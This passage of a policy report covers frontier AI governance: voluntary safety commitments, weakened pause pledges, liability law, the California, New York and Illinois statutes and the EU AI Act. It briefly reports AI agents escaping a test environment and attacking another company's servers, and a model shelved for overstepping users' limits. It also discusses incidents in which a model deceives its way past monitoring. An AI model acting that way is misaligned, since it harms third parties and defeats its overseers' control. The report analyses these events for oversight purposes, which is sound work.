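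FTC investigators could later obtain a private audit report through the kind of demand they sent in October. They could then see whether an auditor had warned a company that its monitoring didn't work while the company kept telling customers that it did. That risk gives directors a reason to take an unfavorable audit seriously, but it may also tempt some companies to hire an auditor who puts as little as possible in writing.

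### Is the Accord worth having?

Critics argue that the companies gave up very little. AI Central says that the six signatories promised less than any of them had publicly demanded, which is a fair description of Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had been calling for binding federal rules. Its claim that every signatory already operates all four layers is harder to believe. Developers do commission outside evaluations, but testing a model is different from auditing a company's controls. If all six already had an internal team and an external auditor, there would have been little point in giving them until 31 December to put both in place.

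Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects to the whole approach. He told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the developers' decisions. His argument applies well to the Accord's weakest point, which is that it sets no penalty for ignoring an audit. A company that is afraid of losing to a rival will be most tempted to ignore an audit when its findings are most worrying.

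Defenders put more weight on what was politically possible. Trump opposes new federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start", not the only thing the companies would ever do. Even a modest promise will do more good this winter than a bill that never passes, because it takes effect in December. The board committee could also help inside a company. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. A direct route to independent directors would have given employees somewhere else to take those concerns, though it would have helped only if the directors were willing to overrule the chief executive.

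The National Law Review argues for the design because a requirement to have working controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which new models could soon make obsolete. Congress could later keep the four layers and add standards for auditors, reporting and repairs.

That prospect worries AI Central more than the Accord's weakness does, because if lawmakers copy a structure that the largest companies wrote for themselves, smaller developers will have to set up the same oversight from scratch. The cost of an auditor and a board committee is probably minor for anyone who can afford to train a frontier model, and Congress could exempt everyone else. The complaint is stronger for developers that publish their weights, because they can't monitor the copies. A law that required monitoring "during training and deployment" could amount to a ban on open-weight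 frontier models. Meta and Nvidia publish the weights of some of their models, and the Accord does not explain how they are to keep their promise to monitor those models during deployment.

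## How well companies have kept their voluntary commitments

The signatories of the White House Accord have barely begun to carry it out, but researchers have had time to check the promises companies made in 2023 and 2024. The leading developers have kept most of their promises about testing and publishing, as far as outsiders can tell. But several have weakened the promises that could have stopped them from training or releasing a model.

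### When does a vague promise count as kept?

In 2023 companies promised the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams. A company that let its team cancel a launch and one that hired two more people but ignored their advice could both claim to have kept that promise. Vague promises are easier to keep, so a company may have a perfect record because it promised very little.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using public documents from all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. To pass on trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Two researchers scored every company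 separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, which the whole group then settled. The group attributes much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments.

OpenAI passed 25 of the 30 questions, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%, while the average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed the commitments only that July. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Some companies' scores, and therefore the average, were inflated because companies whose models made no images or audio automatically passed the questions about labelling AI-generated content.

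These scores can't show whether the promises changed how the companies behaved. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fit the commitments better.

### What companies did and what they disclosed

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on any question for which they found no public evidence. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, and the average score was about 17%. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the company scores it reports. Some of the eleven may protect their weights well but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, so a zero means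 that outsiders can't confirm a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Still, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme against insider threats, which reveals little that a thief could use, and other companies could do the same.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure directly, using 100 indicators, and reports an average score of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier and close to the 37 of 2023. The average fell partly because the index added new indicators and companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of effort in responding to the researchers.

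The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI got a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text. The grades are for safety in general, so they are a poor measure of whether companies kept their commitments. For example, one indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which none had promised to do.

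Such evidence can reveal little about companies' practice, as events soon after the index came out showed. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June. By then, OpenAI's staff had already seen one of the warning signs that preceded July's attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders didn't know this. The reviewers couldn't see whether OpenAI was running its evaluations safely, though they may have been right that these were the broadest in the industry. The institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

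### Who published a safety framework?

The easiest Seoul promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Twelve companies have done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not, including Mistral and Z.ai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight such companies among the 20 that eventually signed, perhaps because it defines a framework more strictly.

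According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in June 2026. The institute describes Z.ai's approach as deferring to government guidance. This isn't what Z.ai promised, though it might be a reasonable policy for a company under Chinese regulation. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 that same month without having told the public which dangers would have stopped it from releasing them.

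A published framework may not commit a company to much, either. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding for such a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing wording on every point would have scored 54%, so most could have promised more by borrowing from other frameworks. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, which is too weak a commitment to break.

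The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score.

### Releases that came before the paperwork

A late system card matters because people start relying on a model, or using it in attacks, the day it comes out. With several releases in 2025, companies had to choose between delaying the launch and publishing the system card late.

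xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, another name for a system card, although its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it published no results until 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. Stelling and colleagues point out that the draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber evaluations. The final framework, published that August, left them out. xAI was free to revise a document that it had labelled a draft. But it dropped a standard just after releasing a model that failed it, and it published no explanation of the change.

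Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it had already tested the model for safety. Calling the release experimental does little to justify the delay, because an experimental model is just as dangerous to its users as a finished one with the same abilities. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Those commitments set no deadline for publishing test results.

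OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than the "current" industry frontier, so whether GPT-4.1 needed a report depends on what "current" meant. If it meant the best models of July 2023, GPT-4.1 needed a report, since it was more capable than GPT-4. If it meant the best models at the time of each release, GPT-4.1 didn't need one, because OpenAI already had stronger models.

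The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with its forthcoming o3 model. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. METR, one of the outside testers, said it had examined o3 in a relatively short time. Automation can reasonably shorten some tests, but it helps much less when an expert has to work out why a model behaved strangely. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum testing time, so even a very short test would have met them.

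Companies can also start using a model internally before testing is finished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal deployment, so OpenAI may look worse partly because it was more open.

Model cards published on time can still omit important safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found the technical categories in more than 90% of them, while the safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

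### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of dangerous ability with safeguards. Anthropic wrote in it that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

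The pledge always had an exception. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, as GovAI explains, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to lobby the US government to regulate the risk. The exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the pledge was unconditional. GovAI faults Anthropic for failing to correct them.

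Anthropic's policy affected at least one set of releases. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 protections for relevant models, and it says the policy led it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests. When it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons:

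1. It had found thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models were out by the time such studies finished.
2. It had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments and rivals to act together. Washington had instead put competitiveness and growth first.
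3. It might be unable to meet the policy's highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

Competition makes voluntary commitments harder to keep. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic could have kept its policy's old structure and defined the higher levels so they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

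The pledge to pause also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger the pause. Without the pledge, the company can be more honest about the danger. It promised instead to publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

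Critics mostly accept that the problem is real but reject Anthropic's solution. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release won't have the same effect. It also thinks that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge.

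Anthropic's reasons are good reasons to admit that it might not pause, but they are less convincing as reasons to remove every fixed threshold that would require a pause. For example, it could have required its board to approve any release above a certain level of capability, as GovAI suggests. That requirement wouldn't depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic openly withdrew the pledge before reaching the levels that worried it most, so it didn't break the pledge in the ordinary sense. But the pledge was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold when pausing became expensive. Semafor quotes a board member who wanted more flexible responses rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to get free. A pledge to pause can't serve that purpose if the company can withdraw it whenever continuing becomes tempting.

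### What changed at the other developers

Google DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, Meta weakened its own, and OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements based on what competitors do.

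Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, made a more systematic comparison. He collected every public version he could find of the twelve companies' frameworks, traced each commitment from one version to the next, and checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
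| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across the twelve revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. If new commitments count as changes, the share falls to just under half. Where companies gave an account of what they had changed, they did not clearly announce 64% of the changes. This includes 30% that they did not mention at all; for the rest, they named only the general kind of commitment that changed. Companies were more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

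For example, Google DeepMind once described AI that dangerously accelerates research as AI that might double the pace of 2020–2024. Its newer description refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the line. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models, but its 2025 framework makes outside evaluation discretionary, and the company did not include this in its list of 12 changes. OpenAI has continued to let government testers examine its models, so a weaker promise doesn't always mean worse behaviour.

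Anthropic is usually better than its rivals at showing changes to its safety policy. It has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, including *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which made only five material changes. It did not publish one for the much larger revision that dropped the pause pledge.

These numbers warrant some caution. Claude models did much of the coding, which could bias a study that includes their maker, Anthropic, although the results don't especially favor the company. No second person coded the changes independently, and the model coders often disagreed about what counted as clearly announced. Counts, such as the 57 commitments Meta added in one revision, also give every commitment the same weight, even though losing one promise to pause could matter more than gaining several promises to write reports.

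### Do promises survive competition?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the Future of Life Institute's findings that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes companies moving from general principles to specific requirements in research, testing and release. Both are partly right, because companies have written more procedures and publish more about their models' risks, while the rules that might force them to stop have become weaker.

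Competition explains this pattern fairly well. A system card costs little compared with training a model, and publishing one gives rivals almost no advantage. A company that pauses, however, could lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic has said that this affected its decision, so competition weakened at least one important promise. The other companies' motives are less clear, and they may have changed some early thresholds simply because those were bad guesses.

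Companies have also held back models when no law required it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals carried on. Both decisions probably cost the companies money, and they are evidence against the view that companies will release anything they can sell.

But neither decision is good evidence that written promises work. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but it had removed references to cyber operations from its policy only six weeks earlier. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped users' limits, not because it had crossed a capability threshold. Executives made both decisions at their own discretion and could decide differently next time without breaking a promise.

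Anthropic's ASL-3 protections in 2025 and OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in 2026 are better evidence, because each company's framework called for stronger safeguards and the company put them in place. Those promises let the companies go ahead once they had added protection, so they were much easier to accept than an open-ended pause. The Accord's promises to hire auditors and set up board committees are also easier to accept than a pause, so the signatories may well keep them. No large developer has yet had to keep a written promise to stop indefinitely while its competitors continued.

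## Binding requirements in existing law, the states and the European Union

Binding requirements apply whether or not a company agrees to them, and authorities such as courts, state attorneys general and the European Commission can enforce them. By contrast, a developer that cancels its own promise to pause breaks no law. Frontier developers already have several binding duties, and more begin on 1 January 2027.

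These duties differ a good deal in how far they restrain a company. Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its new model could help someone make a nerve agent:

- A duty to disclose obliges the developer to publish a summary of those tests.
- A duty to follow its own published policy obliges it to add a classifier if its safety framework calls for one.
- A duty to submit to an audit obliges it to let an outsider check whether it did these things.
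- A duty not to release obliges it to hold the model back while the danger is too great, whatever its framework says.

A company can publish a model's test results, follow a weak framework, pass an audit of that framework, and still release the model. Only a legal duty not to release it would prevent this, and American lawmakers have been reluctant to impose one.

### Liability for harm

American tort law applies to AI developers, though it wasn't written for them. To win a negligence case, a person has to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused them an injury the law compensates. Under one well-known test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose monitoring a set of hacking tests costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $300 million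 break-in from 2% to 1%. The monitoring prevents $3 million of expected harm, so a company that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's test. In a real case the two sides would dispute those percentages, because nobody has good figures for how often an agent escapes its test environment.

Voluntary frameworks can also matter in court. If every other large developer screens requests about nerve agents and one doesn't, a jury may treat its failure to screen as evidence of carelessness, even if the company never promised to do so.

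Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning, in some states even if it took reasonable care. Courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother sue Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. She allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

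OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in the same month as Conway's ruling. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued because ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The court rejected his claim partly because he hadn't shown negligence, since OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. Documented precautions therefore seem to improve a developer's chances in court.

Both cases were about what a chatbot said to or about one person. A hospital whose network failed after a criminal used a jailbroken model would have a harder time suing the developer. It would need to show that the developer's poor safeguards were a cause of the damage, even though the criminal's actions and perhaps the hospital's own weak security also contributed. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a crime it should have foreseen, but they are cautious about doing so. Many states also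 don't let a business recover purely financial losses in a negligence suit, so the hospital might not be compensated for lost revenue.

A major advantage of liability over the state laws below is that damages usually grow with the harm. But a company worth $5 billion can't pay for a $50 billion disaster, so the prospect of being sued gives it no extra reason to prevent the last $45 billion of damage.

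Legislators can also reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or accept EU requirements or a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Under that rule, the company that carelessly skipped the $2 million of monitoring would not have to compensate its victims.

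By contrast, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### What the three state laws have in common

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though the largest duties in Illinois don't begin until 2028.

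All three cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The laws are about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

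1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend itself by showing that the information is in a chemistry textbook, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it. This addresses the problem of developers each claiming to add almost nothing to a danger that earlier models created.

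A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. It must follow this framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A covered company must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. Under this rule, a company that published its test results about six weeks after launch, as xAI did with Grok 4, could face a penalty if the model and company were large enough. A company also couldn't avoid the report by saying, as OpenAI said of GPT-4.1, that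 its model isn't at the frontier, because the legal test is the amount of computing used, not how the model compares with its competitors.

When a company releases a model in stages, the report is due at the first stage that counts as deployment. New York and Illinois define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that gets early access to look for flaws in its own software is using the model, so the report is due when the bank gets access, not at the public launch weeks later.

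Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report, disclose serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trains a very capable model with investors' money faces almost no fines for breaching these duties.

### California: the first of the three

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Large developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The attorney general enforces the law, according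 to the Governor of California's (2025) signing announcement.

Earlier drafts were tougher. Amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and moved assessments of internal models from public reports to confidential ones, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Earlier proposals also included outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

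The law still protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation. This matters because the attorney general is unlikely to learn from a company's website that the company is ignoring its own framework.

### New York: the bar on dangerous releases is gone

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a kind of duty the other states avoided. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

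Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025. A&O Shearman noted at the time that lawmakers had reportedly agreed to make changes she wanted when they returned in January. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amending bill repealed and replaced the whole original article, and the new text omits the original bar on releases that create an unreasonable risk. The official contents list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) shows the same ten sections as the amending bill, on subjects such as transparency, reporting and violations. The bill's statement of intent says only that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which does not require them to do so.

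The one remaining bar on release is administrative. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

New York's law requires more than California's in some respects. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California's must describe how the company "approaches" it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can add reporting requirements by regulation.

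New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final text also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Without them, New York has fewer ways than California to find out about a violation.

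### Illinois: an outside audit every year

The Illinois Senate passed the state's law by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes well beyond the other two states' laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

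The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains many of the rules on auditors that the White House Accord lacks. A large company must hire an auditor with demonstrated competence from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit but can't make any payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read everything on its premises and take no copies.

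The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including its requirement that the company follow its own framework. The law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe or the framework is adequate.

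Companies must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York. The fines are the same as New York's, and a company can also be fined for failing to have an audit.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the state disclosure requirement and whistleblower rules begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties in 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no date, so on a literal reading it applies from 2027. But a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, and Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. A cautious company will publish the report anyway, since California and New York require one.

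Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have created a de facto national standard. That is plausible, because a developer that runs one service nationwide would find it awkward to write a different safety policy for each state.

### California's laws on auditors

California added two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers can choose whether to use one. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls it a voluntary framework.

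SB 813 could still affect lawsuits. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The company can show the audit to a jury as a sign of care, and the plaintiff can reply that it missed the fault that caused the harm. This is a sensible compromise, because companies would look for the most lenient auditor if an audit gave them complete protection.

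AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits AI controls needed for compliance with state law must register with the same agency from 1 January 2029. Registered auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject for that company in the previous 12 months. Each report has to describe what the auditor couldn't assess. An auditor that breaks these rules risks removal from the register and referral to the attorney general.

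A licensed accounting firm can follow its own profession's standards instead of most of these rules. This is reasonable for conflicts of interest, but it doesn't guarantee that the firm's staff understand AI agents.

### An attack that the reporting rules may miss

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It is doubtful that the attack counted as a critical safety incident. The term covers four things:

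1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Nobody died in the attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for including it is deception, because the agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. But OpenAI could answer that escaping isn't the same as deceiving anyone, and that it wasn't running its monitors on those tests.

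This gap is partly deliberate. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. They had a fair reason, since a state office that receives thousands of reports about trivial faults may overlook a serious one. But a break-in at another company's servers is not trivial, and officials would want that warning before someone gets hurt. New York and Illinois have kept the same four categories, so a similar break-in in 2027 might not be reportable there either.

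The laws do cover a developer's internal use of its models in other ways. The developer's framework must address models that get around oversight, and the developer regularly sends the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. California's attorney general can also rely on older laws, as he did in his November lawsuit against OpenAI.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no minimum revenue.

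A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

It must also keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

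These duties are broad, so the EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to make them concrete. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act but must prove in some other way that it complies.

The safety chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't leave out cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy sets no thresholds, or manipulation, which OpenAI's policy leaves out.

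A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally before it reaches the EU market. It also agrees to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. This is close to a duty not to release, but the company still writes the criteria for what is acceptable. Under the code, a first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

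Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it has serious and substantiated concerns, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three state laws gives an official a comparable power. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that generally make developers assess and disclose their own risks, which is accurate about the developers' duties but leaves out the Commission's powers.

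Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and let the company respond, so it would have been unusual to complete a case by December 2026, four months after the power began.

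The Act also has a gap for incidents like July's. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches therefore probably didn't apply.

### The regimes side by side

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
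|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Before release | Published framework | Published framework, disclosure statement | Disclosure statement; framework from 2028 | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk reduction; model report under the code |
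| At release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report, start date unclear | Technical documents, summary of training data |
| After release | Follow framework, send internal-use summaries | The same | The same summaries; follow framework from 2028 | Keep assessing and reducing risks |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
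| Outside audit | None required; SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate verifiers and auditors | None required | Every year from 2028 | External evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for disclosure statements | Attorney general; the emergency agency for disclosure statements | European Commission |
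| Can the enforcer stop a dangerous release under this law? | No | No | No | Yes |

### A release in March 2027

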